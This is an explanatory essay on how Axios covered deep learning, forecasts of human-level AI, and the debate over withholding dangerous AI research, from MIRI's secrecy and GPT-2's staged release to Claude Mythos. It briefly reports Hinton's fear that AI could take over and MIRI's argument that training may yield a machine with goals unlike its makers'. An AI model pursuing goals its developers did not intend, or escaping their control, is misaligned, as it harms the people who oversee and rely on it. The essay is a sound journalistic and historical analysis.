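A correct account would fit in the roughly forty words of LeVine's two sentences, so Smart Brevity doesn't explain the mistake. He could have written that the software compares the network's answer with the label, the correct answer given by a person, and that backpropagation then works out how much each weight contributed to the error, so that the software can adjust them all. A short format does, however, exclude an example against which readers can check the explanation. MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017), published two weeks after LeVine's report, spent several paragraphs on a network that learns to recognise hot dogs. In that example, the labels are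 clearly the record of which pictures contain a hot dog.

The format may also be why Hinton felt that the context of his conversation with Axios "wasn't properly reported", as he told Ford in 2018. By his account, he had been asking whether the brain uses backpropagation. If it doesn't, he said, whatever it uses instead would be worth trying in machines. He had not meant that researchers should stop using backpropagation, which he called "the mainstay of all the deep learning that works".

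Hinton may be right about the context. In the passage on unsupervised learning, only LeVine's paraphrase ties his suspicion to artificial networks. But his remark about the graduate student concerned the future of the field, and he also complained to MIT Technology Review that most conferences consisted of "making minor variations" when researchers should be asking what was deficient in their methods. So he wanted something new in 2017, even if he never wanted to throw out the old method first. Ford let the people he interviewed revise their words, so Hinton's answer to him is a considered statement of his views a year later, but weaker evidence of what he said in Toronto.

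### The year 2029 or the year 2200

Waddell led the Axios issue of 27 November 2018 with Ford's book, under the headline "The quarrelsome field of AI". Ray Kurzweil, a director of engineering at Google, expected machines as intelligent as people by 2029. The roboticist Rodney Brooks called this "nonsense". He thought machines would be about as smart as a mouse by then, and that humanlike intelligence might arrive by 2200.

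According to Ford's introduction, he asked each person for the year by which they thought human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving. Waddell left out the 50% condition, so Kurzweil's and Brooks's guesses look like firm predictions. They were also the two extremes. Most of the others would answer only anonymously, and the average of all 18 answers was 2099, a better guide to opinion in the field than either man's guess.

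Kurzweil argued that progress is exponential and that his colleagues suffered from "engineer's pessimism", meaning that they expected future work to go at the pace of their own recent work. Brooks had estimated on his blog that AI was only 1% of the way to human intelligence, but neither he nor Kurzweil had a good way to measure how far there was to go.

Waddell sided with the doubters. Under "Why it matters", he wrote that the basics of AI were still unsettled more than half a century after the field began, which suggested it was far from mature. But engineers can improve a technology quickly without agreeing on a theory of it. David Duvenaud, a colleague of Hinton's at Toronto, told MIT Technology Review that deep learning resembled bridge-building before physics, when somebody would add pillars, the bridge would stay up, and pillars would become the new fashion. The lack of an agreed theory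 is a good reason to distrust any confident date for human-level AI, including a late one.

Few of the people Ford interviewed thought deep learning would reach human-level AI by itself. Many of them agreed that the most promising next step was unsupervised learning, which Hinton had wanted. Waddell compared it to a child who learns about the world by wandering around, prodding things and getting into trouble. He quoted Andrew Ng, who had led AI work at Google and Baidu, as saying that no parent had ever pointed out thousands of coffee mugs to a child, as engineers did with computers.

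### A warning about hubris

Waddell returned to these doubts in the Axios issue of 22 August 2019, the day before LeVine left. His lead, "AI hubris", described a kind of resource curse in which deep learning's success had drawn people away from other approaches. Some researchers thought AI might never match even a child without those approaches. Yoshua Bengio, who had just shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, urged young researchers not to accept the pioneers' words without question.

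Gary Marcus of New York University made the most specific criticism. He thought deep learning lacked common sense, so a machine could not truly understand a passage of fiction or tidy a cluttered home for guests. He wanted researchers to build basic knowledge of the world into their systems, partly by borrowing from symbolic AI, an older approach in which programmers write out the relations between things. Hinton had told Ford that the older approach rested on "a very naive mistake", because a mind can take in and produce symbols without using them in between.

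Waddell ended the email version with Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, who said the data supported "continuing success" but nobody could tell how far it would go. The website version, Axios' *A reality check for AI hubris* (2019), added the item's only dated forecasts. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist who thought the field too focused on deep learning, still expected it to drive another 20 years of advances, and the investor Frank Chen guessed 40. The website version also added the item's most testable claim about what machines couldn't do, which was that computers could answer basic questions about a text but usually had trouble with anything the text did not spell out.

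### The labels go and backpropagation stays

Researchers did find a way to use backpropagation to train networks without hand-made labels. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, learns mainly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. The text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it. In the two-weight example, the target would come from the next word, and every other step would be the same.

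Much of what this required already existed when LeVine met Hinton. Three months earlier, Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design that most language models use. Hinton also told Ford that Bengio had once trained a network to predict the next word of real text, and that the network had learned on its own which words had similar meanings.

Hinton was therefore right that networks could learn with fewer labels, but his suspicion that this would mean getting rid of backpropagation was wrong. Whitehill's prediction was also wrong, at least for conversation, since chatbots trained by backpropagation can joke and talk at length. The fear in MIT Technology Review that researchers had "wrung nearly all we can out of backprop" looks wrong too.

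The researchers who told Ford to watch unsupervised learning did better, although language models learned mostly by reading and very little by wandering around. Later stages of training are a little closer to Waddell's picture of the child, because in reinforcement learning a model tries out answers or actions and receives a reward for the good ones. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its 2026 model, credits years of work on reinforcement learning as well as on the initial training. If the critics meant that predicting text would not be enough, they have a point, but reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of the same deep networks, so it does not take the field beyond deep learning.

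Marcus's criticism has held up less well on text. Current models routinely draw inferences that a passage leaves unstated, without anyone having written out common sense for them. In a 2018 lecture, described in an excerpt from Robert Wright's book *The God Test* (Fortune, 2026), Hinton argued that a system works better if people put no linguistic knowledge into it, because it then acquires a great deal of that knowledge on its own. That is roughly what happened. Marcus's example of the cluttered home is a separate test, since it also requires a capable robot. The charge that deep learning crowded out other ideas is hard to judge because nobody knows what the neglected approaches would have achieved with the same money.

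Hinton had distrusted backpropagation in 2017 because it was unlike the brain, and he kept looking for an alternative. In December 2022 he published one, the forward-forward algorithm, which did not perform quite as well. A few months later he changed his mind. At an MIT Technology Review conference in May 2023, he pointed out that a language model with about a trillion connections knew far more than any person, although the human brain has about a hundred times as many. He thought backpropagation might therefore be a better way of learning than the brain's, and he worried that this might give machines an advantage.

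Hinton left Google that month. Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he cited his age, 75, and his new view of how digital intelligence compares with people. Goodyear recounted in *The "godfather of AI" says he's worried about "the end of people"* that Hinton had once thought AI would not surpass human intelligence in our lifetimes, but now found it "conceivable" that AI could take over. Neither LeVine nor Waddell had raised that danger in their items on Hinton and Ford, and Waddell had mentioned warnings about superintelligent machines in "AI hubris" mainly to contrast them with the field's more basic problems.

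### GPT-6 Astra and the forecasts of 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." He personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company is not officially calling the model AGI (Horne, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also thought it was "sort of" here.

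Astra's abilities are well beyond anything Waddell's sceptics described. It scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99% on ARC-AGI-3, which compares AI with people on unfamiliar problems. It also helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. But the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3 said after testing Astra that it saw meaningful progress and was not claiming the model was AGI, according to the Australian magazine Information Age. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, offered to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

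Much of this dispute is about definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", whereas Toby Walsh was thinking of all human cognitive abilities. A model could meet OpenAI's definition without meeting Walsh's. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that no definition was stable enough to support a verdict either way. Ford's question in 2018 had the same weakness, and some of the 171-year gap between Kurzweil's and Brooks's forecasts may reflect different definitions.

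The Forecasting Research Institute used a stricter definition than OpenAI's when it polled a panel in April and May 2026. It asked when AI would outdo professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, assuming it does happen, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 2047. Together, the experts' figures imply that the overall chance reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065. That is still decades earlier than the average of the forecasts Ford collected, although he asked different people and defined the goal more loosely.

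The panel may itself have been too cautious. Its median forecasts put the longest software task that a model could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 at between three and four hours of a human expert's work. By December the strongest models often finished tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Kurzweil's 2029 is still three years away and may prove too early under a strict definition, but it now looks much closer to the truth than 2200. Brooks's comparison with a mouse is hard to defend for mathematics or programming, though as a roboticist he may have been thinking more of the physical world.

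## Whether dangerous AI research should be published

LeVine and Waddell wrote little about machines escaping human control, but from August 2018 Waddell covered a related dispute over whether AI researchers should publish work that others could use to do harm. Biologists and nuclear scientists had long argued about dual-use research, which can do good or harm. Computer scientists, who had a strong tradition of openness, were only starting to have the same argument.

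### A proposal for peer reviewers

LeVine introduced Waddell to subscribers in the Axios issue of 12 August 2018. Waddell opened the issue with a proposal from a group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body that publishes dozens of academic journals. The group wanted peer reviewers to judge whether authors had properly considered the harm their work might do.

The group had posted its proposal in March, and it was later published as *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021). The proposal compared computer scientists to doctors who describe a treatment's benefits and ignore its side effects. Under the plan, authors would discuss good and bad effects near the end of a paper and support both with references. Someone applying for a grant to automate a common task, for example, would have to discuss the people who do that task for a living.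 As a starting point, the group suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had already received significant media coverage. This rule would be easy to apply, but it would do least for new kinds of research, whose harms journalists have not noticed yet.

Zhedong Zheng, a doctoral student at the University of Technology Sydney, told Waddell that "bad guys" can always misuse new technology and that researchers cannot control them. Other opponents said that nobody can predict how people will repurpose a result. Hecht and his colleagues replied that scientists already predict the benefits of their work when they apply for funding, so they can hardly claim that its harms are unpredictable. This doesn't answer Zheng's objection, because an author may foresee a misuse and still be unable to prevent it.

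Brent Hecht, a professor at Northwestern University, still wanted journals to publish potentially harmful papers, provided the authors discussed technologies and policies that might limit the damage. Waddell reported this in Axios but left out the penalty Hecht and his colleagues proposed, so Hecht's position looked more lenient than it was. They thought a scientist who kept choosing "anti-social research" should find it hard to get a job or a promotion, as a plagiarist does. They also wanted reviewers to be very critical of grant proposals that would probably do more harm than good.

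### Scharre's test

Two of Waddell's sources went further than Hecht and said that in rare cases researchers should not publish at all. They were Jack Clark, strategy and communications director at OpenAI, then a nonprofit research organisation, and Paul Scharre, who ran a programme on technology and national security at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Clark agreed that withholding work would set research back but thought it was justified. Scharre said one reason to withhold a harmful finding was that it was difficult to discover but easy to reproduce.

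Waddell didn't explain the reasoning, which is easiest to see by comparing the four possible cases.

| | Easy to reproduce | Hard to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to discover** | Secrecy helps most, because publication would remove the main obstacle | Secrecy helps less, because readers would still need rare skills or equipment |
| **Easy to discover** | Secrecy gains little time, because other people will soon find the same thing | Secrecy adds little, because cost or skill is the real obstacle |

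A flaw in widely used software is a good example of the top left case. An expert may need months to find it, but an attacker who reads a full description may need only an afternoon to exploit it. The test omits the software's maker, who needs the same description to repair the flaw. Complete secrecy would leave users exposed to anyone who found the flaw independently, so security researchers usually tell the maker first and publish later.

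### MIRI stops publishing by default

On 22 November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on how to make very advanced AI safe, announced that it would keep most of its new results to itself. In an unsigned item on 27 November, Axios called this the most extreme reaction yet to the questions Waddell had raised in August. It attributed the decision to MIRI's worry that open publishing could speed progress towards an unchecked superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people. Unlike the danger raised in August, this one does not require a malicious user.

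MIRI (2018) worried that its ideas about safety might help other people build more powerful AI. Probability theory can't sort cat pictures on its own, but it was central to the invention of machine learning, and MIRI's ideas might prove similarly useful. Publishing them would be safe if they were more like interval arithmetic, which makes calculations more trustworthy, but no faster, by giving an upper and a lower bound for each result. MIRI's researchers did not think they could tell in advance which ideas would help build more powerful AI.

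MIRI had other reasons that Axios left out. Its researchers said they thought more freely in private, where they did not have to consider the consequences of each idea in advance. They also doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-formed thoughts, and expected to work faster if they spent less time explaining themselves. MIRI accepted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit staff, get useful criticism and raise money.

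A theoretical insight fits Scharre's test well, since it may take years to find and an hour to read. But Scharre meant findings already known to be harmful, while MIRI withheld results because it could not tell whether they were harmful. Under its policy, somebody had to make a case for releasing a result. This was much more restrictive than a ban on rare dangerous papers, and outsiders could not check whether the hidden work was dangerous or even any good.

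Axios reported that MIRI had received money from "AI dystopians," including the investor Peter Thiel and the Future of Life Institute, which it described as Elon Musk's. Readers had a right to know about the funding, but the label made a view about risk sound like a gloomy temperament. It would have been a poor description of MIRI itself, whose director, Nate Soares, wrote in the same announcement that never building human-level AI would be a tragedy comparable to AI wiping out humanity.

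The item also quoted Clark, who thought MIRI's experiment would produce useful data on what happens when a research organisation stops publishing. It included a line from OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI said it expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. Those concerns led OpenAI to reduce its publishing less than three months after the item appeared.

### OpenAI withholds GPT-2

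OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained it on text from eight million web pages, and it could continue a prompt with a page or more of fairly coherent prose.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the release of a paper and a much smaller model, but not the full model, its training code or its dataset. The researchers feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abusive posts, or to impersonate others online. They called the decision an experiment, said they were not sure it was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model.

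Waddell led the Axios issue of 21 February with the row that followed. He wrote that OpenAI was withholding "the computer code", which was imprecise, because it had released code for generating text. More importantly, OpenAI had withheld the trained weights, which let anyone run a model without paying to train it.

Dario Amodei, one of the GPT-2 researchers, defended the decision by pointing to social media. He said the designers of Twitter and Facebook had not considered that they might be "changing the nature of discourse and information in a democracy". This is a good argument for thinking about harm early, though it does not show that secrecy is the right response. A stronger reason for caution is that OpenAI could never recall weights that people had already downloaded, whereas a social media company can change its product after discovering a problem.

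Critics accused OpenAI of staging a media stunt and stirring up fear and hype. They also said the delay was pointless because GPT-2 was a larger version of earlier work and others could copy it fairly cheaply. The web version, Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), named some of them. Sam Bowman of New York University said the compromise slowed researchers down without "a real long-term safety impact", and Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and Nvidia thought the risks were still very far away. But Kristian Hammond of Northwestern called the decision "amazingly responsible".

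Hugh Zhang of Stanford made a fuller case for release in *OpenAI*, an open letter in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. He argued that secrecy suits technologies that destroy things, such as nuclear weapons, but that technologies that deceive people lose most of their power once everybody knows about them. Photoshop had not wrecked society, he wrote, because people had learned to distrust photographs. Eric Zelikman, also at Stanford, replied in the same magazine with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. One of his main worries was astroturfing, the faking of popular support with many invented comments. Public awareness, which Zhang relied on, is a weak defense against this, because readers who know that machines can write comments still can't tell which ones people wrote, and may stop believing the genuine ones too.

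### Was GPT-2 hard to discover and easy to reproduce?

The best evidence on this came from Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), he estimated the cost of copying the model.

1. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics chips a month to train.
2. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed 80 chips for a month.
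3. A server with eight chips cost $7.34 an hour to rent, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost roughly $50,000.
4. Trial and error might double the bill to about $100,000.

He expected another organisation to need at least a couple of months.

By this reckoning, the method fails Scharre's test because it was not hard to discover. OpenAI had enlarged its own published model and described the result in a paper. The weights come closer to passing because they were expensive to produce but are easy to copy. Withholding them would therefore stop a spammer with little money, but not a government or a large company. Howard thought the most likely serious misuse was a foreign power spending that much on disinformation, and that ordinary people would need the same tools to detect and resist it.

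The test therefore supports a short delay at most. OpenAI had claimed little more than that. It said it wanted to limit who could release such a model at first and give the field time to talk. Howard wrote on 15 February that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model. Within days he told Waddell that OpenAI had done "the right thing" but had communicated the decision badly.

### The claim to be first

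Waddell wrote that OpenAI was the first major research outfit known to have used "the rationale of safety to keep AI work secret". Zhang made much the same claim in a footnote. But in November Axios had called MIRI "the first to stop openly publishing all of its findings", and had given safety as the reason. The two statements can both be true only if MIRI, which Axios had called prominent, was not a major research outfit. The February issue does not mention MIRI.

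"Secret" also describes MIRI's policy better than OpenAI's. MIRI refused to share the technical details of its new research, while OpenAI published a paper, samples and a small working model. Waddell could more safely have written that OpenAI was the first large AI laboratory known to have announced a working model and held it back for fear of misuse.

### OpenAI as a source

Waddell quoted people on both sides, but not equally. In August, two experienced policy specialists and a professor argued for more caution, while a doctoral student and an anonymous commenter on the forum Hacker News argued against it. In February the academic critics were stronger, but Bowman and Anandkumar appeared only in the web version. All three issues quoted someone from OpenAI. OpenAI had also let journalists try GPT-2 before the public could, which was partly why critics suspected a stunt. Waddell reported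 this suspicion and disclosed that Axios had accepted the early access.

Axios Future gave misuse far more room than loss of control. Misuse was the subject of the lead items in August and February, while MIRI's fear of an unchecked machine got one sentence in the third item of the November issue. That sentence didn't explain the fear, although MIRI's announcement contained an explanation short enough for Axios's Smart Brevity style: evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented birth control, and training might similarly produce a machine whose goals differ from those its makers intended.

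Waddell's news judgement was good, however. He reported the argument about withholding research six months before GPT-2 made it famous, so regular subscribers had already read about it when the row began. For that first report he interviewed Clark, who later co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement.

### Nine months of staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release. It would publish larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time, while sharing the biggest with selected partners who studied the risks.

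| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | OpenAI's assessment at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | People might misuse the full model on a large scale |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a similar system |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

The critics were right that others could copy the model, but less right that this made the delay meaningless. When OpenAI reviewed the policy in August, nobody had publicly released a full-size version, although several groups could have done so. The company Hugging Face and a team at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had chosen to hold back their own larger models. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, the independent researcher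 Conor Leahy said he had replicated GPT-2 and would release it in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. Scharre's test treats reproduction as a technical matter, but these cases show that the choices of those who reproduce a result also count.

OpenAI's partners used the time to measure the danger. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. Software could recognise GPT-2's text with accuracy in the low to middle 90s, but OpenAI thought a working system might need 99.9% or more. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine posts would flag 50,000 in every million.

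OpenAI released the full model in November. By then other groups had published larger ones, and the Cornell team had found the full version only slightly more convincing than the August version, with credibility scores of 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10. The lack of strong evidence of misuse was reassuring about the smaller versions, but it could not establish what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February.

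CSET reported that machine-learning researchers had often criticised OpenAI's decision, while people working on AI policy had mostly welcomed it. The field did not agree in 2019 on firm rules for publication, but in 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, much as Hecht's group had suggested.

### Clark's second thoughts

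Clark and Amodei later became co-founders of the AI company Anthropic. Five years after GPT-2, Clark (2024) looked back at the decision with some regret in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. The misuses OpenAI had predicted did happen, he wrote, but mostly much later, with far better models, and with less effect than he had feared. The most disruptive use had probably been one that OpenAI did not list, mass-producing poor-quality content to make money. He also thought OpenAI should have run more experiments before making such strong claims.

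Clark suspected that withholding GPT-2 had led more people to copy it, because they wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. This is plausible, and Leahy's first announcement fits it, but several other groups followed OpenAI's example. Clark's argument about cost is stronger. He put the price of training GPT-2 at $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024, both deliberately high estimates. A model that is hard to reproduce one year may be easy to reproduce a few years later, so withholding it can only delay others. In 2018 Clark had accused scientists who avoided ethical questions of abdicating their responsibility. By 2024 he was more worried about acting on confident predictions, although he still wanted governments to monitor what AI could do.

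OpenAI revised its account the following year. It now said its caution over GPT-2 had been out of proportion to the model's power and had come from a belief that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden leap, Nolan reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (2025). Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, said this belief had played no part. The 2019 announcement supports him, since it discusses fake news, impersonation and spam but never mentions human-level AI. Brundage also said that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each step. That is true from May 2019 onwards, but in February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months.

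### Claude Mythos

In 2026 Anthropic made a similar decision about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it thought too dangerous for general use. The technology site The Decoder compared the case with GPT-2 and noted that the evidence for Mythos Preview was much better. OpenAI had mostly imagined what people might do with its model, while Mythos Preview had already found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. Such vulnerabilities are close to the ideal case for Scharre's test, because a flaw can be very hard to find but easy to exploit.

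Anthropic took less than three months to release a public model of the same class, Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic added safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology, and it has kept this arrangement. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has the safeguards, while organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedicine must apply for Mythos 5.2.

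Anthropic keeps its weights and sells access to its models, so it can check who is asking, block some requests and change its mind later. OpenAI could not have done this with GPT-2 in 2019, because it was publishing files for people to run on their own computers. But Anthropic can lose some of that control to the state. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, an earlier version, Mythos 5, became unavailable, and the company restored it to a set of American organisations after the US government approved.

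The arrangement gives defenders a head start without keeping the model from everyone else. This is closer to what security researchers do than to the outright suppression Clark and Scharre discussed in 2018. But Zhang's complaint that outsiders need open models to verify a laboratory's claims applies more strongly here than it did to GPT-2, because OpenAI published GPT-2's full weights after nine months, while Anthropic has not published the weights of either Fable or Mythos.
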